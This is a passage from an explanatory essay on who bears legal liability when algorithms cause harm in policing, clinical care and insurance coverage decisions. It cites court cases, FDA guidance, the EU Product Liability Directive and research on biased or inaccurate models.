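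Some policies try to prevent even that use. The Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2023), a policy template, states that it is "for internal use only" and creates no higher duty of care in civil claims. Under the League's later version (2025), a breach can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Such wording may make cities more willing to adopt strict rules, because they need not fear losing a lawsuit over them. But it leaves the person in jail with no rights under the policy.

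The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to use of facial recognition technology* set up a working group to write a model policy. The model policy, from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, allows only algorithms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has evaluated. NIST publishes results for bad algorithms as well as good ones, so an algorithm can meet this requirement even if it performed badly. The policy also calls for a minimum accuracy in every demographic group, but leaves the percentage blank.

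| Rule | Who can enforce it | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky League of Cities template | The police department; prosecutors in the 2025 version | Discipline or criminal charges |
| Fourth Amendment, as applied to Osorio | The person arrested | Damages, unless the officer has immunity |
| Detroit's policy after the Williams settlement | Williams, through a federal court, until 2028 | A court order against the city |
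| *Arteaga* | A defendant in New Jersey | An order to disclose details of the search |
| California's SB 524 | The law names nobody | The law sets no penalty of its own |
| British equality duty, as applied in *Bridges* | A person affected, through the courts | A declaration that the police acted unlawfully |

Detroit is the clearest case of a departmental policy becoming an enforceable duty, but that took a wrongful arrest and a lawsuit. Legislatures could act earlier. According to ID Tech, a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. A good law would require the detective to tell the judge that software identified the suspect, where the suspect ranked in the results, what any other searches found, and what independent evidence supports the match. The department would be responsible for training and for keeping the search records, and would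 compensate anyone it jailed without independent evidence, even if the officer had immunity. In Lipps's case, a detective looking for independent evidence could have asked for her bank records before the arrest instead of waiting for her lawyer to produce them.

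## Who answers when clinical AI harms a patient?

A person arrested on a false match can sometimes prove the mistake with bank records, as Lipps did. Patients rarely have such clear evidence. Most were ill before anyone consulted an AI system, so a hospital can argue that the illness caused the harm. To win compensation, a patient has to show what would have happened if everyone had done their job properly, which is harder when the system is opaque.

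### One X-ray, four forums

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses software to analyze chest X-rays before the radiologist sees them. The software marks a 58-year-old woman's X-ray as normal and moves it to the end of the queue. The radiologist glances at the X-ray and agrees. Eleven months later, another doctor finds lung cancer where the X-ray had shown a faint shadow, and the cancer has spread.

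*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes four ways of answering for clinical AI: legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The woman could try all four, but she would have to prove something different in each.

She is most likely to win compensation through a malpractice suit. She must prove that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the skill and caution a reasonable professional would show) and harmed her as a result. Her lawyer can show the old X-ray to other radiologists and ask whether a competent colleague would have noticed the shadow. They don't need to understand the software to answer, which makes the radiologist the easiest person to sue. Courts have hardly considered how far a competent radiologist may trust software that is usually right, so the answer to that question is less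 clear.

Opacity matters much more if the patient sues the software's developer. One missed tumour does not prove that the product is defective, since even a good system misses some. She would need to know how often the software misses shadows like hers, which version the hospital ran and where the hospital set the threshold. The developer and the hospital hold this information.

She would also have to prove a chain of events. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that better software would have flagged the shadow, an 80 per cent chance that the radiologist would then have acted, and a 70 per cent chance that earlier treatment would have saved her. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45 per cent, and civil claimants normally need more than 50 per cent. Juries seldom multiply the probabilities themselves, but an expert for the developer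 can show them the calculation. Some American states soften the rule by compensating patients for a lost chance of survival.

A complaint to the state medical board requires much less proof. The board can discipline a doctor for careless work even if it harmed no patient. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The board can reprimand the radiologist or restrict their licence, but it cannot award the woman money and has no authority over the developer.

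The hospital is best placed to find the cause, because its managers chose the software and can compare its results with patients' later diagnoses. But the woman has no right to take part in the hospital's internal review, and nearly every state keeps the records of such reviews out of malpractice trials so that doctors will speak frankly. An interpretable model would not remove this secrecy, because it comes from the law. She can sue the hospital for its employees' mistakes or, in many states, for choosing or supervising its equipment badly.

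The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can order a recall without proof that the software harmed this woman. Hospitals must report a death or serious injury within ten working days of learning that a device may have contributed to it. But this depends on someone suspecting the device, and after eleven months the hospital may blame the radiologist for the missed cancer and never file a report.

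### The heart tests in Alabama

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to find out whether he had inherited the congenital heart defect that had recently killed his father. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic, which licensed a screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas company.

According to the Alabama Supreme Court in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), the clinic's staff carried out the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software labelled each result normal or abnormal, and no doctor at HeartWise checked the report. Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images of Sampson's heart before Sampson died. The report listed the ultrasound measurements as normal, and Saylor read the electrocardiogram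 himself and thought it was normal too. A nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson, and his mother remembered the nurse practitioner agreeing that he was healthy. Seventeen days later he collapsed and died of an inherited heart condition.

His widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and both doctors. The trial judge ended the whole case without a trial, but the Supreme Court revived much of it:

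| | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Revived, because the clinic had never asked the judge to rule on it | Ended; no evidence that the clinic's posters and brochures changed Sampson's decision |
| The two doctors | Revived, for the same reason | Not alleged |
| HeartWise | Ended | Revived; some evidence that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |

Under HeartWise's licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court concluded from the licence that HeartWise had agreed to supply the software, enter the measurements correctly and return a report. Sampson's widow had alleged failures in reading the scans, diagnosing him and referring him to a cardiologist, all of which were the doctors' job.

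The court had more reasons for ruling in HeartWise's favour than the licence, the only one that *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives. It accepted that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of its protocols, the rules that separate normal results from abnormal ones. But the widow neither alleged nor offered evidence of such a mistake. Her own cardiologist testified that the programme was meant for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it. The court added that her complaints concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice act governs, and both sides agreed that the act did not cover HeartWise.

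So the licence narrowed what HeartWise could be negligent about but did not make it immune. A patient who could prove that the protocols were wrong might have won, but proof would be hard to get because the protocols were proprietary. It also seems unfair that a contract Sampson had no part in should define what the company owed him.

The fraud claim partly avoids this difficulty. HeartWise's brochure promised a "comprehensive screening", and the widow's experts thought the tests fell short. A jury can compare that promise with a list of the tests without seeing the protocols, much as the FTC does in a deception case. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the advertising was false. One judge would have ended this claim too, because Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister.

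### A model that spread before outsiders tested it

Proving that a program's rules are wrong usually takes thousands of patient records, which one family does not have. Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They tested the model's first version on the records of 27,697 patients, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them.

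At the threshold they tested, the model caught 843 of the 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent, yet it produced alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so it seldom alerted doctors to a case they were neglecting. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The standard of care depends partly on what a reasonable hospital ought to know. After 2021, a family suing over an alarm that failed to sound could therefore have cited the Michigan study against any hospital that kept using the alarm without checking how well it worked there.

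Epic's second version did much better in the 2026 test at four health systems, though it too had spread among hospitals before the results were published. In 2024 the FDA authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by Prenosis, which gives hospitals an alternative that a regulator has examined.

### When software needs no FDA review

The FDA had not reviewed the first version of Epic's model. Whether such software needs a review depends on a law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's current guidance, lists four conditions that exempt software must meet:

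1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives health professionals recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables those professionals to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

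The fourth condition makes transparency a requirement for exemption from regulation as a device. Two programs might use the same facts to recommend the same antibiotic, but only the one that lets a doctor see the basis for its recommendation can be exempt. To meet the condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, how they built and tested it, and which patients the data came from. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or corrupted inputs, such as blood results that a faulty connection failed to deliver. These recommendations apply whether or not the software is proprietary.

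A doctor also needs time to use this information. The FDA therefore thinks that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, since a doctor is unlikely to be able to check it. Its examples separate products that look much alike:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Still a regulated device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours |
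| Drafts a summary and suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January and revised it again on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the 6 January version. According to National Law Review, the revision dropped most of the language under which software for urgent situations automatically failed the third condition. Urgency now matters mainly because it prevents a doctor from reviewing the reasons for a recommendation. The FDA has also become more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. The guidance is not binding, but under its reasoning a sepsis alarm is almost certainly a device, and so is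 the software that misread the woman's X-ray.

Rewarding developers for openness is a good idea, and doctors can do more with a list of inputs and test results than with a warning that the method is secret. But developers mostly decide whether they meet the conditions, and the legal test is what they intend doctors to be able to review, whether or not doctors review it. A description of the training data also doesn't reveal why the software made a particular recommendation, and a language model's explanation of its recommendation may be false.

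The exemption also affects who pays. If software is exempt from regulation because a doctor can check its reasoning, its developer will argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake. Regulated developers sometimes have a different defence. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's most demanding approval process blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Many AI devices go through an easier process that generally gives no such protection. Medical Economics (2025) points to *Dickson v. Dexcom*, a 2024 Louisiana case about whether the intermediate De Novo process also blocks claims. If courts generally rule that it does, patients could lose the right to sue over many new AI devices.

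### Who should bear the loss?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, thinks current law places too much responsibility on doctors. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy it. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when they have little control over how others build and deploy it.

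In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, it also wants to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Where a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

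Doctors have a good case against taking full responsibility for AI errors. An AI system may recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to check what data the system received. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a "no-win" situation in which doctors must rely on opaque tools and still take full responsibility for the outcome. The X-ray example suggests a further unfairness, which is that patients may sue the radiologist mainly because evidence against the radiologist is the easiest to get.

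Fear of liability can also hurt patients. Doctors who follow the usual standard of care are fairly safe in court, so they may reject an AI's unusual recommendation, such as a higher dose of a drug, even if it is right. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports this argument and adds that the standard may change over time.

The problem with the AMA's proposal is the phrase "as intended". If a developer's instructions require doctors to verify every output, almost any doctor who missed an error will have broken them, so the proposal would protect few doctors. If the instructions require no checking, a radiologist could stop looking at X-rays and still be protected. Protecting doctors would also leave some patients with nobody to sue if developers could still rely on licences like HeartWise's. Legislators should therefore protect doctors only if the same law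 makes a developer or hospital liable instead and requires it to be insured.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses. In these clauses, a customer promises to cover the vendor's legal losses. For example, if a jury awarded a patient $1 million and held the developer 70 per cent responsible, the developer would owe $700,000, but the hospital would have to reimburse it. The developer would then have little financial reason to fix the product. The best defence of these clauses is that a vendor can't control how hospitals use its software and may charge less if they take the risk. It is fair for a hospital to cover losses caused by a threshold it set itself, but not losses caused by a fault in the model.

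Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor clinical AI systems, because flaws in black-box systems are hard to find. They also fear having to pay for what they cannot control. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and answer for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He says the healthcare provider is still liable in most states.

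The hospitals' best argument is that a rare fault may appear once a year at any one hospital but every day across a developer's customers. However, only the hospital has records of the patients the system missed. A sensible law would require hospitals to count the failures, and developers to collect the counts, investigate the failures and warn everyone else.

AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. That objection is reasonable for low-risk software, since the cost of monitoring could drive a cheap and useful product off the market. But it does not justify light monitoring of a sepsis alarm, because patients can die if the alarm fails.

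Another proposal is to compensate injured patients without establishing who was at fault. New Zealand pays people injured by medical treatment from a public scheme, whether or not anyone was careless, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation. Its law covers some failures of diagnosis and equipment. Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argued in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) that AI strengthens the case for such schemes, because patients will find it even harder to prove who made a mistake.

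A compensation fund could pay patients sooner and spend less on lawyers than malpractice litigation, which requires proof of fault. David Studdert and colleagues reviewed 1,452 American malpractice claims in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006). For every dollar paid to patients, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and courts, and the average claim closed five years after the injury.

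But a fund would still have to decide whether the missed diagnosis or the disease caused the harm, so the woman with lung cancer would need evidence that earlier treatment would have helped. The fund would also pay many more people, probably in smaller sums. And developers would have less reason to be careful, as with the American vaccine fund, unless they paid a levy that rose with the number of injuries involving their products.

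### Europe's new law on defective software

The EU still relies on lawsuits but has made them easier to win against manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

The new Product Liability Directive settles that software is a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a remote server, though it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The developer counts as the manufacturer and is liable without proof of fault if a defect injures someone. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after sale. The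 developer is also liable for defects that its updates introduce, or that it fails to fix with necessary safety updates. It cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

The rules on evidence are the most useful part for patients. They work in stages:

1. A claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, if necessary in a form that people can easily understand. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
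2. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
3. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

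The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Even so, when nobody can obtain or understand the evidence, the directive can put the developer at a disadvantage instead of the patient, who has the burden of proof in an ordinary lawsuit. The woman with lung cancer could ask for the logs of her X-ray and for test results on similar tumours, and a refusal would count in her favour.

Alicia Sampson's position would have been stronger in some respects. HeartWise could not have used its clause about final decisions to exclude liability to a patient, and a court could have ordered it to disclose its protocols. She still might have lost, since her own experts thought the programme was unsuitable for her husband but not faulty. The advertising would have helped her, because courts must consider how a company presents a product when they decide what safety people may expect from it.

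The directive doesn't make hospitals or doctors liable merely for using a defective product, though a hospital that builds its own software, or substantially modifies someone else's, can count as a manufacturer. Claims that a hospital carelessly chose or monitored an alarm still fall under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025. A court cannot order disclosure of logs that a developer never kept, and the AI Act does not yet require logs from AI in medical devices.

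### Prescriptions without a doctor

Most of these rules assume that a doctor stands between the software and the patient. In Utah, which is testing care without one, an AI company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Politico reported in January 2026 that physicians would first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. According to Tanner, Doctronic has malpractice insurance, and Utah is considering shared liability. Anderson thinks the insurance may be a sign that technology companies are starting to accept some liability.

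Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to receive any compensation a court awards. It also gives the insurer a reason to check the company's error rate before setting a premium. But an insurer normally pays only if its customer is legally liable, and Utah's courts have not yet decided what standard of care applies to software that renews a prescription. The simplest answer would be to hold the software to at least the standard of a competent doctor.

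A second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the safeguards. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

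Starting with strict supervision and relaxing it gradually is sensible, but reviewing a few hundred patients can't rule out a low rate of serious errors. If physicians find none among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be 0.6 per cent. That rate may be tolerable for most acne creams but not for stronger medicines, so a state that extends the scheme should require more reviews where mistakes are more dangerous. It should also set an error rate above which physicians must automatically go back to approving prescriptions before patients receive them, since a patient may already be using the wrong cream by the time a later review takes place.

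Federal law may still apply to both pilots. Under its guidance, the FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. The agency chooses not to enforce its device rules for some low-risk products, but a state cannot waive those rules.

HeartWise could point to a licence that left the final decision to the clinic's doctors. Nolla Health cannot easily do that once its AI issues prescriptions that no doctor has approved. It might still point to the physician who checks the weekly sample, so Utah should state now whether that physician also answers for prescriptions outside the sample.

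## Who answers when an algorithm helps deny care?

Patients can also lose treatment because an insurer or a public programme will not pay for it. An insurer that refuses a claim keeps the money unless the patient appeals and wins, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumour gains nothing from the mistake.

American insurers and public programmes use predictive algorithms to approve routine requests without a human reviewer, to estimate how many days in a nursing home or hours of help at home a person will need, and to choose which members get extra attention from nurses. Many of these decisions come before or during treatment. Under prior authorisation, a doctor must ask the insurer to agree to pay before treating the patient. During a nursing home stay, the insurer may keep reviewing whether to continue paying. Patients are still allowed to get care that the insurer refuses to cover, but few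 people can afford a nursing home without insurance.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, lets members choose a private plan, known as Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum per member, so the insurer gains, within limits, by spending less on care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) points out that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. That aim is legitimate, and a nursing home paid by the day has its own reason to keep patients too long. But the treating doctor has at least examined the patient, while the insurer usually works from records.

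### Predicting the day of discharge

nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long they will stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving hospital. It also predicts how far they will recover and how much help they will need at home. Its maker, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, since 2020.

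Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His family thought he needed more and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, his estate became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the company.

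In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota summarised the allegations against UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs say the company used the nH Predict algorithm instead of physicians to decide how much care to cover, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended, and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from the algorithm's output. They also say the company issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal. No court has decided whether any of these allegations are true.

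Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days. If the target applied to an average, staff could still make exceptions, but they would have to offset each long stay with shorter ones.

UnitedHealth denies the central allegations. In 2023 a spokesperson said that nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations", according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). The company called the allegations "unfounded" in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In its 2026 memorandum, the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care, but only its 122 or so medical directors, all physicians, may refuse it.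 It says the directors review each patient's records without relying on nH Predict, and that coordinators use the predictions to plan ahead, for example by ordering safety equipment for the patient's home.

Even if all of that is true, the prediction could still matter. According to the same memorandum, coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay is still necessary. A prediction of a short stay could therefore lead to an earlier review and an earlier refusal, even if the physician who refused never saw the prediction.

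### What a 90 per cent reversal rate means

The best-known figure in the case is the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90 per cent of refusals are reversed on appeal. This figure covers only the refusals that patients appealed, so it is not the tool's error rate, though people often repeat it as one. Potter reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no independent check of the other 9,980.

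The error rate among those 9,980 could be much lower than 90 per cent, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. It could also be high, because the sickest patients may be the least able to fight an insurer. UnitedHealth disputes the figure. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) says the figure appears to rest on data from the whole Medicare Advantage market.

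The same gap appears on a larger scale across Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that insurers in that market refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. That makes roughly 300,000 reversals and 2.8 million refusals that nobody challenged. The figures cover all requests, whether or not software played a part.

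A Senate inquiry in 2024 found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The plaintiffs can use this as circumstantial evidence. But naviHealth had been using nH Predict for UnitedHealthcare since July 2019, so the figures include no period before the tool for comparison. The company may also have changed other practices in those years.

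### A promise in the plan documents

UnitedHealth asked Tunheim to dismiss the whole case because none of the plaintiffs had finished Medicare's four-stage appeals process, which people must normally complete before going to court. In February 2025 he excused them from that requirement. He reasoned that patients who could not pay for care while they appealed might suffer harm that later payment could not repair. He also found that, if the allegations were true, finishing the process was almost impossible because the company paid the few claims that reached the last stages, which ended those appeals without a final decision.

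On the substance, however, Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims, including those for bad faith and unfair insurance practices, because federal Medicare standards displace most state law on the same subject. To decide whether UnitedHealth had acted reasonably, he would have had to judge how it made coverage decisions, which federal rules already govern.

Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. A court can compare that promise with what the company did without deciding whether Lokken needed another month of rehabilitation. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, the patient's family was also left with a claim about what a company had promised. Such promises are a fragile basis for accountability, since an insurer could presumably reword its documents to say that software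 helps to decide.

The claims that survived also determine what the plaintiffs can see. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve, and whether they meant it to replace physicians. The company must also disclose records of its internal AI Review Board, the savings it expected in post-acute care, and the performance reviews and incentives of its care coordinators. But it can withhold the tool's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines, which the court did not consider relevant to a contract claim. The lawsuit may therefore show who made the decisions but not whether the predictions were accurate.

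The plaintiffs now have to define even their harm in terms of the contract. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the claims review they had been promised. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally will not second-guess a price that a regulator has approved. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add that defence.

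No court has yet certified the case as a class action, so the plaintiffs cannot represent other members. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave them until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Both dates may have changed, because the judge invited new proposals in September and Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order from 18 September.

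Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit. The *Memorandum Opinion & Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed part of that case and let the rest continue.

### Hours of care by formula

People who depended on a state for help at home have had more success in court. Idaho's Medicaid programme, which insures people with low incomes or disabilities, gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for their care. In 2011 the state changed how it calculated the budgets, and some fell by 20 or 30 per cent. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for the formula, officials said it was a trade secret.

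The lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, forced the state to disclose the formula. Officials had based it on past records, after throwing out about two-thirds of them because they were incomplete or made no sense. In 2016 federal judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it took away people's benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. He also found the notices and appeals inadequate, and ordered the state to fix the formula and test it regularly. A settlement approved in 2017 protected about 4,000 people's budgets while the state developed a replacement.

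In Arkansas, nurses used judgement to set weekly hours of home care until 2016. The state then began setting them with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Nurses could not tell people why their hours had fallen.

The Verge reported in 2018 that litigation had exposed mistakes in the software. The company that installed it had not properly accounted for diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours of care. Some errors began with the questionnaire. Because an amputee's foot was missing, one assessor recorded that the person had no foot problems.

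The Arkansas Supreme Court decided *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) on narrower grounds than due process, although lawyers often describe it as a due process case. State agencies must tell the public about a new rule and consider comments before adopting it, and the court found that the department had probably not given proper notice that an algorithm would set people's care hours. It therefore kept in place an order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on the plaintiffs. A trial judge struck down the rule in 2018. The state introduced a different assessment the following year, so the case did not end the use of formulas.

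Both groups could rely on law that binds public bodies. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), American courts have treated benefits that a person is legally entitled to as a kind of property, so the government must give notice, reasons and a fair hearing before taking them away. Private insurers generally do not owe anyone due process. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that insurers which withheld workers' compensation payments under a Pennsylvania law were not acting as the state, even though the law authorised them to do so. Lokken's family may have needed an explanation as much as K.W. did, but they first had to identify a promise that the insurer had broken.

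Due process is still a slow remedy. *K.W.* took five years to reach an approved settlement, and it required lawyers and statistical experts that few Medicaid patients could have afforded. The case succeeded because the ACLU took it and because one ruling about a formula could help everyone whose budget depended on it.

### When cost stands in for need

The people in Idaho and Arkansas at least knew they had lost something. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, reports a fault that no patient could have noticed.

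Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The researchers examined its scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. At that cut-off, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

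The algorithm predicted future medical costs, which its designers had used as a stand-in for medical need. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. But care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

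A patient whom the algorithm passed over would just not have received a call from a nurse, and nobody could have found the problem in that patient's file alone. The researchers found it by comparing patients who had the same score, which they could do because the hospital gave them both the scores and the medical records. They also told the manufacturer, which confirmed the result on data from 3.7 million patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost instead reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

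nH Predict could have a similar weakness. How long past patients stayed is not the same as how long they needed to stay, and if insurers cut some of those stays short, the predictions may reproduce the cuts. Nobody has shown that this happened. To check, outsiders would have to compare predictions with patients' later health, and the Minnesota court has not ordered UnitedHealth to disclose the data.

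### Rules that name a physician

Medicare already has fairly explicit rules for private plans. When an insurer decides whether care is necessary, it must consider the patient's medical history, their doctors' recommendations and their clinical notes. It must also employ a medical director, a licensed physician who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of those decisions. A physician or another suitable health professional must review any refusal on medical grounds.

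In February 2024 Medicare's administrators explained how this rule applies to software. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but may not end coverage because of the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition. The rule prohibits much of what Lokken's estate alleges, but it is up to Medicare to enforce it. Patients can appeal a refusal under the rule, though after Tunheim's ruling they may struggle to sue for damages under state law.

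California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates the software itself more strictly. AMA (2024) describes it as the only state law passed in 2024 that specifies when a health plan can use AI to support decisions about medical necessity. Only a physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, not an AI tool, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Decisions must also rest on the patient's own circumstances, not solely on data about a group, and regulators can audit the tool.

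Federal law limits how many people that law helps. If other courts follow Tunheim's reasoning, federal standards will probably displace it for Medicare Advantage, the kind of insurance Lokken had. Federal law also prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs.

The AMA adopted a broader policy in June 2026, opposing the use of autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for a physician's review. It wants insurers that refuse care to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind the decision, which would give American patients something closer to Europe's right to an explanation. It also wants audits every year and after any significant change to a tool. The AMA is not a neutral party either, since doctors earn money from the treatments insurers refuse, and its policy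 binds nobody. But the disclosure would be useful even to someone who thinks doctors order too much care.

### Medicare tries it

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a limited list of services, such as skin substitutes and knee surgery for arthritis. Only a clinician may refuse a request. If a doctor does not ask in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays it.

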